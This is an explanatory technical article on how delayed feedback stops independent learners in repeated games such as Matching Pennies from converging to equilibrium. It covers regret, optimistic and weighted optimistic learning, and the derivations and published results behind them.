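# Learning from stale information about other agents: when delay stops independent learners from reaching equilibrium

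## What does it mean to learn from stale information?

Learning in games is the study of agents that play the same game many times and adjust how they play based on what happened. It draws on game theory and on online learning, the part of machine learning in which a learner must make decisions while the data are still arriving. The simplest models assume that an agent knows how the last round went before it prepares for the next, but in practice this information often arrives late. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2025) gives the example of firms that set their output before they have sales figures for earlier output. In online advertising, a click shows up within seconds, but the sale may follow hours or days later. *Gradient-Free Online Learning in Games with Delayed Rewards* (Héliou, Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2020) cites data from the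 advertising company Criteo in which more than 10% of conversions (the purchases that an ad leads to) were over two weeks old. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) sorts such delays by cause: an effect may take time to show, a computation to finish, or a message to travel between machines.

Delayed data is still useful to a single learner in a stable environment, because it describes the same environment the learner will face next. When several agents are learning at once, the data becomes outdated. By the time an agent observes how its rivals played, they have changed their strategies, partly in response to the agent itself, so its next update is a response to strategies they no longer use.

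Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) give a short history of research on delayed feedback in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*. Work on a single learner goes back at least to 2002. Work on games came later, starting with games with continuous actions, and the methods that restore fast learning under delay date only from 2025 and 2026.

### Matching Pennies

The standard test case is Matching Pennies, about the smallest game in which learners end up chasing each other. Two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, player 1 wins a point from player 2; otherwise, player 2 wins a point from player 1. The payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. In the repeated version, the players play rounds $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$.

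A strategy is the set of probabilities with which a player chooses its actions. Let player 1 show heads with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Player 1 then expects to earn $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ per round, and player 2 expects the negative of that. If $q$ is above one half, player 1 does best by always showing heads. Player 2 then does best by always showing tails, which makes player 1 switch to tails, which makes player 2 switch back to heads, and the cycle repeats. Neither player has a reason to change strategy only when $p = q = 1/2$, because each then expects to earn zero whatever it does. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

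Some papers aim instead for the quantal response equilibrium, in which agents choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games* (Ao, Cen and Chi, 2022) uses a form in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff divided by a "temperature" $\tau$. The lower the temperature, the closer the agents come to always picking the best action and the closer the equilibrium is to a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the two equilibria are the same at any temperature, with each agent playing both actions equally often.

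### What an independent learner knows

An independent learner updates its strategy from its own feedback, without coordinating with the other agents. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning*, a survey by Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), describes the limiting case, in which an agent has access only to its own actions and payoffs. The agent need not know the rules of the game. In an example from Héliou and colleagues, a bidder in an ad auction may not know the reserve price or who else is bidding, although its payoffs come from a fixed game with other players.

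How much an agent can learn depends heavily on what the feedback contains. Under full feedback, an agent learns after each round what every one of its actions would have earned against the others' strategies. If player 2 shows heads with probability 0.6, player 1 receives the payoff vector $(0.2, -0.2)$, meaning that heads would have earned 0.2 on average and tails would have lost 0.2. Under bandit feedback, which is weaker, the agent learns only the payoff of the action it chose. If player 1 shows heads and wins a point, it learns nothing about tails, so it has to experiment. In the method of Héliou and colleagues, for games with continuous actions, the agent plays a slightly perturbed version of its intended action and uses the resulting reward to estimate which way its payoff slopes. When that reward also comes late, the agent must match it to the perturbation that produced it. Fujimoto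 and colleagues and Ao and colleagues assume full feedback, which separates the effect of delay from the effect of having to estimate payoffs.

### Regret and two kinds of convergence

Researchers judge learners in two ways. One is by regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by always playing the best single strategy in hindsight. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability 0.6 for 100 rounds while player 1 mixes evenly. Player 1 expects to earn nothing. Showing heads every round would have earned it 20 points on average, so its regret is 20. Social regret is the sum of all the agents' regrets. An agent has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round approaches zero.

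The other measure is whether play approaches an equilibrium, and the answer can depend on whether one looks at the strategies used in each round or at their average over time. Suppose the two players cycle repeatedly through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads, with the player who has just lost switching each time. After a full cycle, both have shown heads half the time and earned zero. Neither would have done better by sticking to one side, so regret is also zero. Their average play matches the equilibrium, but neither player used the equilibrium strategy in any round.

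This is time-average convergence without last-iterate convergence. In time-average convergence, only the average of past strategies approaches an equilibrium, and play itself may cycle forever. In last-iterate convergence, the strategies actually being played approach it. Averages are enough for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium. If the learners are firms, or programs controlling something, what they do in the current round matters, and Ao and colleagues object that average-based guarantees do not describe the actual path of learning.

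In two-player zero-sum games, low social regret implies that the players' averaged strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Esposito and colleagues recall a classical result, which they credit to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, that if social regret after $T$ rounds is $R$, the two players' possible gains from deviating from their averaged strategies add up to at most $R/T$. This does not hold for games in general. Héliou and colleagues call the relation between regret and Nash equilibrium "feeble at best", and mention games in which players can meet the no-regret standard while using only strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

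### The update, with and without delay

Two update rules recur throughout this literature. A gradient learner takes its current strategy and shifts it a little towards the actions that did well in the latest round. A regularised-leader learner (the full name is "follow the regularised leader") instead adds up the payoffs from all the rounds so far and picks the strategy that would do best against the total, less a penalty for extreme choices. In symbols, agent $i$ with strategy $x_i^t$ and payoff vector $u_i^t$ in round $t$ chooses

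$$x_i^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} \Big\{ \eta \Big\langle x, \sum_{s=1}^{t} u_i^s \Big\rangle - h(x) \Big\}.$$

The angle brackets denote the total payoff that strategy $x$ would have earned, and $h$ is the penalty, or regulariser. The step size $\eta$ (also called the learning rate) sets how far the learner moves in response to one round of feedback.

The gradient rule is the special case where $h(x)$ is half the squared length of $x$ and the strategies are unconstrained. The maximum is then at $\eta$ times the summed payoffs, so each round adds one term, giving $x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \eta u_i^t$. If $h$ is instead the negative entropy, a penalty that is smallest when all actions are equally likely, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of $\eta$ times its total payoff. This version is called multiplicative weights.

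Delay changes one symbol. With a delay of $m$ rounds, the newest payoff vector available after round $t$ is the one from round $t-m$, so the sum stops there:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} \Big\{ \eta \Big\langle x, \sum_{s=1}^{t-m} u_i^s \Big\rangle - h(x) \Big\},$$

and the gradient step becomes $x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \eta u_i^{t-m}$. Until the first report arrives the sum is empty, and the agent keeps its starting strategy through round $m+1$. A delay of zero does not mean that agents see each other's next move. It is the ordinary case, in which an agent knows everything up to round $t$ when it chooses for round $t+1$.

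For Matching Pennies, as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the delayed gradient rule comes down to

$$p^{t+1} = p^t + \eta\,(2q^{t-m} - 1), \qquad q^{t+1} = q^t - \eta\,(2p^{t-m} - 1).$$

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, $m = 3$, and player 2 has cut its probability of heads from 0.6 in round 7 to 0.45 in round 10. With current information, player 1 would lower its own probability of heads by 0.01. With the information from round 7, player 1 raises that probability by 0.02, which is twice as large a change and in the wrong direction. Errors like this can push learners away from the equilibrium.

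A constant $m$ is a simplification. Esposito and colleagues let each round's feedback arrive after a different, unknown delay, so feedback can arrive in bunches and out of order. Delay also differs from forgetting. Li and colleagues contrast "$m$-step delayed feedback", in which an agent's record is missing the latest $m$ rounds, with windowed feedback, in which the agent has the latest rounds but has lost the early ones.

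### Four kinds of staleness

"Stale information" covers several situations, and authors do not always say which one they mean.

So far we have treated the case of late payoffs, where the agent finds out only in round $t$ what its actions would have earned in round $t-m$, but has up-to-date knowledge of its own strategies. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) defines the setting this way. The agent's next strategy may depend on its own strategies up to the present round, but on payoffs only up to round $t-m$.

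An agent may also be late in seeing the others' actions or the state of the world they share. Matching Pennies has no state, since every round starts afresh, but most games that interest engineers do. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models teams of reinforcement-learning agents (agents that learn by trial and error from rewards) in which every part of an agent's view has its own delay. An agent receives information about itself almost at once, but information about a distant teammate takes longer to arrive. In one example, an agent at step 3 still has information about one teammate from step 0. The rewards in this model depend on the true current state, so only the agents' observations are out of date.

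Agents built on language models have the same problem. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "stale state problem". A model reasons at length about a scene, in this case a road full of moving cars in the game Frogger, and receives no new observation until it has acted. When there are several such agents, one agent's actions can make another's information stale. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) describes an agent that reads a plan and acts on it although another agent has written a correction in the meantime. *CoAgent* (2026) attributes the problem to agents seeing shared files or databases only when they make a tool call (a request to an outside program), so their information gets older between calls.

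A third possibility is that the agent holds a policy snapshot, a record of another agent's strategy at an earlier time. A snapshot contains the other agent's probabilities, say 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, whereas an observed action shows only which side came up. An agent with a snapshot $m$ rounds old responds to the strategy the other agent had $m$ rounds ago.

Finally, an agent's strategy can be out of date even when its information is fresh, because the agent has not yet updated it. This happens under asynchronous updating, where agents revise their strategies at different times, with no common clock. If player 2 in Matching Pennies revises only every fifth round, then just before each revision its strategy takes no account of the last four rounds, even if it has observed them all. Hsieh and colleagues study agents that become active one at a time and cannot tell how many rounds the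 network as a whole has played. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents compete in shooter games, runs the game and every agent in separate threads and advances the game at fixed intervals, even if a slow agent is still computing its next action.

A slow model call can cause two of these delays at once. In the tests Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The World Won't Wait*, a game keeps running on the agent's previous command while a language model works out the next one. The agent is therefore late to update, and its new command responds to a state that has already passed. They measure the second delay as "action age", the time from observation to when the action takes effect. In one game of Snake, the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the game moved every 667, so a turn that was safe when the model observed the game ended in a collision. GPT-6.1-sol needed about 19 seconds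 per response. It beat Jev, a faster decision model, in five of six games when the games paused for each response, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 to Jev's 13.51. These agents were not learning during play, so the scores show the effect of acting late but not what happens when both sides adapt.

### When late payoffs and old snapshots are the same thing

In one large class of games, late payoffs and old policy snapshots have identical effects. The class is matrix games with full feedback, in which each agent has finitely many actions and a table gives the payoff for every combination. Let $A$ be player 1's table. For Matching Pennies it holds $+1$ where the coins match and $-1$ where they differ. If the players use strategies $x_1$ and $x_2$, player 1 expects to earn

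$$U_1 = x_1^{\top} A\, x_2 .$$

The payoff vector is the slope of this quantity with respect to player 1's own strategy. Because $x_1$ appears only once, as a multiplier, it drops out when we take the slope, leaving $u_1 = A x_2$. Fujimoto and colleagues note that, for any number of players, an agent's payoff vector does not depend on its own strategy.

An agent whose payoff feedback arrives $m$ rounds late receives the vector $A x_2^{t-m}$ in round $t$. An agent that instead receives a snapshot of its rival's strategy from round $t-m$ can compute the same vector if it knows the payoff table $A$. If both agents use the same update, they play the same strategy in every round. This also holds with more than two players if the snapshots of all the others date from the same round. Theorems about late payoffs in such games therefore also apply to agents that respond to old copies of each other.

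The agent's own past play does not matter to the update. Suppose player 2 showed heads with probability 0.6 in round $t-m$. Player 1 earned 0.16 on average if it was showing heads with probability 0.9 at the time, and lost 0.16 if it was showing heads with probability 0.1. In both cases, heads would have earned 0.2 on average and tails $-0.2$, and the update uses only these two values.

The match holds only with full feedback. A late report that "you won a point in round $t-m$" concerns only one action, and the agent has to remember which one. A late sighting of the rival's coin provides more information than that report but less than full feedback. An agent that knows the payoff table can convert heads into the payoff vector $(1, -1)$ and tails into $(-1, 1)$. These vectors average out to $(0.2, -0.2)$ over many rounds, but each one is far from that average.

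### Continuous actions

The match can also fail when agents choose a number, such as a price or a bid, and their payoff is a curved function of that choice. The feedback is then a gradient, the slope of the agent's payoff with respect to its own action, measured at the actions everyone played. This slope generally depends on the agent's own action as well as the other agents' actions. Suppose two firms produce amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ at no cost and sell at a price of $10 - a_1 - a_2$. Firm 1 earns $a_1(10 - a_1 - a_2)$, and the slope with respect to its own output is $10 - 2a_1 - a_2$.

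Suppose that in round $t-m$ firm 1 produced 2 and firm 2 produced 3, and that firm 1 has since gone up to 4. The late gradient is $10 - 4 - 3 = 3$, so firm 1 would expand. If firm 1 instead has a snapshot of its rival's output and knows the demand curve, it can compute the gradient at its own current output, which is $10 - 8 - 3 = -1$, so it would cut back. The rival's action is equally old in both calculations, but the late gradient also uses firm 1's own old action, and this second source of error affects which continuous games settle under delay. Esposito and colleagues use late gradients, evaluated at both players' old actions.

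Continuous actions alone do not cause the difference. In a 2026 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues let two players choose any vectors $x$ and $y$ and give the first a payoff of $x^{\top} B y$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix. The slope of the first player's payoff in $x$ is $By$, which does not depend on $x$, so a late payoff again amounts to an old snapshot of the rival, as in Matching Pennies.

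## Why can one round of delay stop learners from settling?

Old information can make an agent move the wrong way, as player 1 did when it responded to a three-round-old report. In Matching Pennies these errors add up over time, whereas random errors would largely cancel out. They add up because the players circle the equilibrium in one direction, and a report from earlier in the circle always pushes them outward.

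### Why plain learners spiral outward

Let $a = 2p - 1$ be player 1's lean towards heads and $b = 2q - 1$ player 2's. Both leans are zero at the equilibrium, so we can draw the state of play as a point $(a, b)$ on a plane with the equilibrium at the centre. The distance from equilibrium is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Without delay, the gradient rule becomes

$$a^{t+1} = a^t + 2\eta\, b^t, \qquad b^{t+1} = b^t - 2\eta\, a^t .$$

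Each round moves the point by $2\eta\,(b, -a)$. This step is at a right angle to the line from the equilibrium to the point, so it ends slightly outside the circle on which it started. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $1 + 4\eta^2$ every round. For example, if $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the distance is 0.2. With $\eta = 0.1$, player 2 lowers $q$ to 0.48, player 1 stays at $p = 0.6$, and the distance rises to 0.204.

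Smaller steps overshoot less, and with infinitely small steps the point would stay on the same circle. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves that, in this limit, the players' average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium even if their strategies never settle. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, derive a general formula for the gap between the smooth path and the path of finite steps. For Matching Pennies, this formula gives an outward drift that raises the logarithm of the distance from the equilibrium by $(2\eta)^2/2$ per round, which agrees with the Pythagoras calculation. They also show that such drift can make a stable equilibrium unstable.

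According to *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025), plain gradient play also fails to converge in every unconstrained bilinear game (a zero-sum game with payoffs of the form $x^{\top} B y$).

### How optimistic learning pulls play inward

A player would do better to respond to its rival's next strategy. In their 2026 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues analyze the ideal case, in which each update uses the payoffs of the coming round. Independent learners cannot do this, because those payoffs depend on strategies that both players have yet to choose. But the calculation shows how much a perfect forecast would help. In Matching Pennies, the squared distance would shrink by a factor of $1 + 4\eta^2$ every round, the same factor by which it grows for plain learners.

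Optimistic learning replaces the perfect forecast with a guess. In its ordinary form, the agent assumes that the next payoff vector will be the same as the latest one. A regularised-leader learner therefore counts the latest vector twice in its total, once as a record and once as a forecast. A round later it swaps the old forecast for a new one, so for a gradient learner the update is

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \eta\, u_i^t + \eta\,\big(u_i^t - u_i^{t-1}\big).$$

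The last term extends the most recent change by one more round. If player 2's lean has just fallen from 0.04 to zero, player 1 acts as if the lean were already −0.04.

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, applied this rule to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial data and another learns to tell it from real data. Training them amounts to a zero-sum game and tends to cycle. The paper proves that plain gradient play diverges in a simple bilinear game, whereas optimistic play converges to equilibrium in the last iterate. In a small test where the first network only had to learn the average of some data, plain training circled the right answer and optimistic training reached it. Common fixes such as momentum made the cycles smaller but did not remove them.

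*Interaction Matters* (2018) proves that optimistic learners with a suitable fixed step size approach equilibrium exponentially fast in bilinear games. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) gives an example outside bilinear games in which plain learners still spiral outward, while learners using a closely related optimistic method still converge.

### What one round of delay does

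The players move about $2\eta$ radians around the circle each round, so a report that is $m$ rounds old describes a point about $2\eta m$ radians behind the current one. The push is at a right angle to the old position, so it tilts outward from the tangent at the current position by about $2\eta m$ radians. This phase lag is why delay pushes the players away from equilibrium rather than just slowing them down.

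Suppose player 2 has been slightly lowering its probability of heads, $q$, each round and has just reached $q = 0.5$. Player 1 should now stop raising its own probability of heads, $p$. But if its information is one round old, it responds to the previous $q$, which was still above 0.5, and raises $p$ again. At every turning point, a player whose information is $m$ rounds old continues in its old direction for $m$ rounds after it should have stopped.

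The table below shows this moment for four kinds of learner. In each case, both players use the same rule with a step size of 0.1. They are at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, and until now they have circled at a constant distance.

| Learner | Value of $q$ player 1 responds to | Player 1's next $p$ | Change in distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no delay | 0.500 | 0.600 | +2.0% |
| Plain, one round late | 0.520 | 0.604 | +5.8% |
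| Optimistic, no delay | 0.480 | 0.596 | −1.8% |
| Optimistic, one round late | 0.501 | 0.600 | +2.3% |

In the bottom row, the latest values of $q$ that player 1 knows are 0.539 and 0.520. Player 1 assumes that $q$ will fall by the same amount again and predicts 0.501, which is almost exactly player 2's current value. The forecast therefore only makes up for the delay, instead of putting player 1 a round ahead of player 2 as intended. As a result, an optimistic learner with one round of delay does about as badly as a plain learner with no delay.

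### How fast play spirals

In their 2025 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the effect for any delay. They also let the agent count the latest payoff as a forecast $w$ times instead of once. Ordinary optimistic learning has $w = 1$ and plain learning has $w = 0$, while larger values of this look-ahead weight are a possible remedy for delay. The update is

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \eta\, u_i^{t-m} + w\eta\,\big(u_i^{t-m} - u_i^{t-m-1}\big).$$

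The derivation is easiest if we combine the two leans into one complex number, $z = a - ib$. Its length is the distance from equilibrium, and its angle is the position on the circle. Multiplying by $i$ turns a point by a right angle, so the two players' updates become a single equation:

$$z^{t+1} = z^t + 2i\eta\,\Big[z^{t-m} + w\,\big(z^{t-m} - z^{t-m-1}\big)\Big].$$

When $\eta$ is small, the distance barely changes over a few rounds, and play mostly rotates by $2\eta$ per round. The old position is then approximately $z^{t-m} \approx (1 - 2i\eta m)\,z^t$, and the change over one round is approximately $2i\eta\, z^t$. Substituting these, and using $i^2 = -1$, we get

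$$z^{t+1} \approx \Big[1 + 2i\eta + (m - w)(2\eta)^2\Big]\, z^t .$$

We now take logarithms, using $\log(1+x) \approx x - x^2/2$. The imaginary part gives the rotation, which is $2\eta$ per round. The real part gives the change in the logarithm of the distance:

$$\log |z^{t+1}| - \log |z^t| \approx \Big(m - w + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)(2\eta)^2 .$$

A positive result means that play spirals outward, and a negative one that it spirals inward. The three terms in the bracket correspond to the three effects described so far:

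- **Delay ($+m$).** Each step has a length of $2\eta$ times the distance from the centre and tilts outward by an angle of $2\eta m$. Its outward part is therefore about $m(2\eta)^2$ times the distance.
- **Optimism ($-w$).** As the players go around the circle, the direction of the push turns towards the centre. Extending the latest change in the push therefore adds an inward pull.
- **Discretisation ($+\tfrac{1}{2}$).** This is the overshoot of a straight step along a curved path, and it remains even without delay.

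Without delay, the inward pull of ordinary optimism exceeds the outward push of discretisation by half a unit, so the learners spiral in towards equilibrium. One round of delay adds a whole unit of outward push. This leaves a net outward push of half a unit, so the learners spiral away instead. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not change its direction, because the step size multiplies all three effects equally.

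With $\eta = 0.01$, play rotates by 0.02 radians per round, so a full cycle takes about 314 rounds. The factor $(2\eta)^2$ is 0.0004. For optimistic learners without delay, the logarithm of the distance falls by 0.0002 per round. Halving the distance lowers its logarithm by 0.693, which takes about 3,500 rounds.

| Learner | Delay $m$ | $m - w + \tfrac{1}{2}$ | Distance from equilibrium at $\eta = 0.01$ |
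|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | $+0.5$ | doubles in about 3,500 rounds |
| Optimistic | 0 | $-0.5$ | halves in about 3,500 rounds |
| Plain | 1 | $+1.5$ | doubles in about 1,200 rounds |
| Optimistic | 1 | $+0.5$ | doubles in about 3,500 rounds |
| Optimistic | 10 | $+9.5$ | doubles in about 180 rounds |

With one round of delay, the distance grows by only about 6% per cycle, so the spiral is hard to notice at first. With ten rounds, the distance more than triples per cycle. The formula leaves out higher powers of $\eta$, which matter more as the delay gets longer. Solving the update equation exactly for $m = 10$ gives a doubling time of about 200 rounds, compared with 180 from the formula.

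The extra-gradient method, which also looks ahead, has the same weakness. A learner takes a trial step, checks the payoffs there, and uses them for its real step. Adibi, Mitra and Hassani (2023), in *Min-Max Optimization under Delays*, ran it on simple problems where it converges without delay and found that even small delays can make it diverge. They also prove that both extra-gradient and plain gradient play still converge under delay if certain technical conditions hold, including in games with a built-in pull towards equilibrium.

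### Divergence and regret

Fujimoto and colleagues derive two theorems from the growth rate. Both concern Matching Pennies with unconstrained strategies and a regulariser of half the squared length, where both players use ordinary optimistic learning with a delay of at least one round.

By Theorem 7, the players' distance from equilibrium grows without limit, because with $w = 1$ the bracket in the formula equals $m - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is positive for every $m \geq 1$.

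By Theorem 6, their social regret after $T$ rounds is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. Without delay, it would stay below a fixed limit however long they played. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2026) gives a limit for the optimistic version of multiplicative weights that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. An optimistic learner's worst-case regret against a hostile opponent is also of order $\sqrt{T}$, so one round of delay removes the benefit of playing against another learner of the same kind.

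The square root comes from a trade-off in the step size. The players' actual payoffs cancel out in a zero-sum game, so their social regret depends only on what each could have earned with a fixed strategy. That amount is large if the rival's strategies, summed over all rounds, lean towards one side. (Without constraints, a large enough fixed strategy could earn any amount, so the proof allows only strategies no larger than the average of those played.) With a small step size, the players circle the equilibrium slowly and spend on the order of $1/\eta$ rounds on one side before crossing over, so the summed lean is of order $1/\eta$. A large step size shortens these stretches, but the spiral multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about $e^{(m - 1/2)(2\eta)^2 T}$ over $T$ rounds. A step size of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ balances the two effects, keeping the growth bounded and the regret of order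 $\sqrt{T}$. Without delay, the spiral shrinks, so the players can keep a constant step size and the regret stays constant.

Esposito and colleagues' explanation of the loss also applies beyond Matching Pennies. In the usual proof for optimistic learners, the error in each forecast depends on how far the players have moved since the previous round. The update also pulls each player towards their previous strategy, which offsets an error of that size. Under delay, the error depends on how far the players have moved since the round described in the report. The pull does not offset the movement between that round and the previous one.

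The theorem applies only to ordinary optimistic learning. *Optimal Learning in Games under Delayed Feedback* (Zhuang, Tsuchiya and Ito, 2026) avoids regret growth of order $\sqrt{T}$ by running $m+1$ separate copies of an optimistic learner. Delay takes away last-iterate convergence, but even with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the players' average strategies still approach equilibrium when strategies are true probabilities, because $\sqrt{T}$ is small compared with $T$. The remaining error then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$.

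### When probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1

The unconstrained game allows "probabilities" below 0 and above 1. This makes the mathematics tractable, because the same equation holds everywhere, but it leaves out what happens at the edges. With $\eta = 0.01$ and one round of delay, optimistic players that start at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$ reach an edge after about 8,000 rounds. The derivation no longer applies there. Theorem 7 cannot hold literally in the real game, because the distance cannot grow without limit. The edges could help the players settle, or they could only limit the size of the cycle.

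Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) defend the unconstrained game as a testing ground, arguing that researchers proved several results there first and later extended them to constrained games, including the convergence of optimistic learning without delay. But those precedents concern convergence, and a proof that play diverges in the unconstrained game does not show that it fails to settle when strategies are constrained.

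Plain learners without delay can fail to settle even when their strategies are bounded. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* describes gradient learners confined to a box that continue to cycle or move outward until they hit the walls. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) reports that multiplicative-weights learners approach the boundary of the strategy space and fluctuate near it, even if the equilibrium mixes all the actions. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies a version in which the players update on the actions they actually draw. In Matching Pennies, their strategies moved away from the even mix and into the corners, where each player always shows the same side. One round of delay makes an optimistic learner act much like a plain one, so we expect the delayed learner not to settle either.

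The constrained simulations that Fujimoto and colleagues ran in 2025 support this. In Matching Pennies with a step size of 0.01 and a delay of ten rounds, the social regret of ordinary optimistic learners oscillated and remained fairly large. The researchers also varied the delay and the look-ahead weight in runs of 100,000 rounds. Regret was small only when the weight exceeded the delay, and at long delays it was sometimes not small even then. This fits the formula, in which the spiral changes direction between $w = m$ and $w = m + 1$.

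They also simulated a weighted form of Rock–Paper–Scissors, with the entropy regulariser, a step size of 0.1 and a delay of four rounds. The growth formula does not strictly cover this case, because it was derived for a different game, regulariser and constraints. Play still moved away from the equilibrium at weights of 3 and 4, faster at 3, and converged at 5 and 6.

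## Can learners cancel a delay by predicting further ahead?

In Matching Pennies with small learning steps, play spirals inward when the look-ahead weight $w$ exceeds the delay $m$ by more than one half. An agent whose feedback is ten rounds late could therefore count the latest payoff eleven times instead of once. Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) call this weighted optimistic learning. They prove that it restores bounded social regret in all games with finitely many actions, and convergence in a large class of zero-sum games.

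### Filling in the missing rounds

An agent preparing its strategy for round $t+1$ lacks $m+1$ payoff vectors: those of the latest $m$ rounds and that of the coming one. An ordinary optimistic learner fills in only one of them. A weighted optimistic learner chooses

$$x_i^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} \Big\{ \eta \Big\langle x, \sum_{s=1}^{t-m} u_i^s + w\,u_i^{t-m} \Big\rangle - h(x) \Big\}.$$

With $w = m+1$, every missing round gets one copy of the latest known payoff vector.

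Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, had reached a similar idea for a single learner. They applied it to forecasting the weather two to six weeks ahead, where forecasters issue several forecasts before they can check the first. They show that a delayed learner is the same as an undelayed optimistic learner with a bad forecast, one that deletes the payoffs that haven't arrived yet. A good forecast should estimate the sum of all the missing payoffs. Counting the forecast $w$ times also gives it a larger step size than the rest of the record. Hsieh and colleagues also separated these two step sizes, after finding that a crude form of optimism has no obvious benefit under delay.

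The earlier example with $\eta = 0.1$ and $m = 3$ shows what the weight does. Player 2 lowers its probability of heads by 0.05 per round, from 0.65 in round 6 to 0.45 in round 10. Player 1 is preparing for round 11 and has seen payoffs up to round 7. Heads would have earned it 0.3 in round 6 and 0.2 in round 7, so the payoff is falling by 0.1 per round. The weight sets how many rounds player 1 extends this fall:

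| Weight $w$ | Payoff of heads that player 1 acts on | Round with that payoff | Change in player 1's $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 7 (latest known) | +0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 8 | +0.01 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 10 (latest played) | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 11 (coming) | −0.02 |

A weight of 3 cancels the delay, and a weight of 4 puts player 1 one round ahead, as ordinary optimism would without a delay.

In the example the payoff falls along a straight line, so the forecasts are exact. A Taylor expansion covers the general case. For a gradient learner, the update moves the strategy by $\eta$ times

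$$u_i^{t-m} + w\,\big(u_i^{t-m} - u_i^{t-m-1}\big).$$

Let $\Delta u_i^t$ be the change in the payoff vector from round $t$ to round $t+1$. If this change is nearly the same from one round to the next, then $u_i^{t-m} \approx u_i^t - m\,\Delta u_i^t$, and the difference in brackets is approximately $\Delta u_i^t$. The whole expression becomes

$$u_i^t + (w - m)\,\Delta u_i^t + \text{error}.$$

A plain learner without delay would follow the first term. In the second, each unit of weight offsets one round of delay. The error consists only of differences between successive changes, such as $\Delta u_i^t - \Delta u_i^{t-1}$. Strategies move by an amount of order $\eta$ per round, so $\Delta u_i^t$ is of order $\eta$ and each piece of the error is of order $\eta^2$. Small steps therefore make the error negligible, but the number of pieces grows roughly with the square of the delay.

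### The guarantees and their step sizes

The regret guarantee depends on how wrong the filled-in payoffs can be. In the example, player 1 fills in four payoffs of 0.2 for heads, a total of 0.8. The true payoffs in rounds 8 to 11 are 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, a total of −0.2. The error of 1.0 is ten times the change per round, because the four guesses are off by one, two, three and four rounds' worth of change. For a delay of $m$, the multiple is

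$$\lambda = 1 + 2 + \dots + (m+1) = \frac{(m+1)(m+2)}{2}.$$

Fujimoto and colleagues show that with $w = m+1$, each agent's regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{h_{\max}}{\eta} + \lambda^2 \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|u_i^t - u_i^{t-1}\big\|^2 - \frac{1}{4\eta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|x_i^t - x_i^{t-1}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $h_{\max}$ is a constant that depends on the regulariser. The second term is the cost of forecast errors. The third is a deduction that grows with how far the agent's own strategy moves from round to round. An agent's payoffs change only because other agents move. Summed over all agents, the payoff changes are at most $L$ times as large as the strategy changes, where $L$ is twice the largest payoff in the game. With a step size of $\eta = 1/(2\lambda L)$, the two sums cancel. For $N$ agents, this leaves a social regret of at most $2\lambda N L h_{\max}$, which is of order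 $m^2$ and does not grow with $T$.

In Matching Pennies, $L = 2$, so the step size is 0.25 without delay and about 0.0038 with a delay of ten rounds. The regret bound rises by the same factor of 66.

This guarantee holds for any number of agents and does not require a zero-sum game. But social regret is a weaker measure outside zero-sum games. It can be negative there, as Esposito and colleagues point out, so the total can be small even when one agent's regret is large. For a single agent's regret, the 2025 paper gives only a bound of order $m^{3/2}\,T^{1/4}$, which grows with time, though more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

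The convergence guarantee covers zero-sum polymatrix games, where each pair of linked agents in a network plays a two-player zero-sum game and each agent must use the same strategy against all its neighbours. With $w = m+1$ and a step size of at most $1/(\sqrt{8}\,w^2 L)$, the strategies the agents play converge to a Nash equilibrium. For Matching Pennies with a delay of ten, the step size can be at most about 0.0015. The regulariser must also get infinitely steep at the edge of the strategy space, as the negative entropy does when a probability approaches zero.

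The proof tracks a quantity that combines the distance from equilibrium with the sizes of the latest moves, because the distance alone may not shrink every round. It shows that this quantity always falls, but not how fast.

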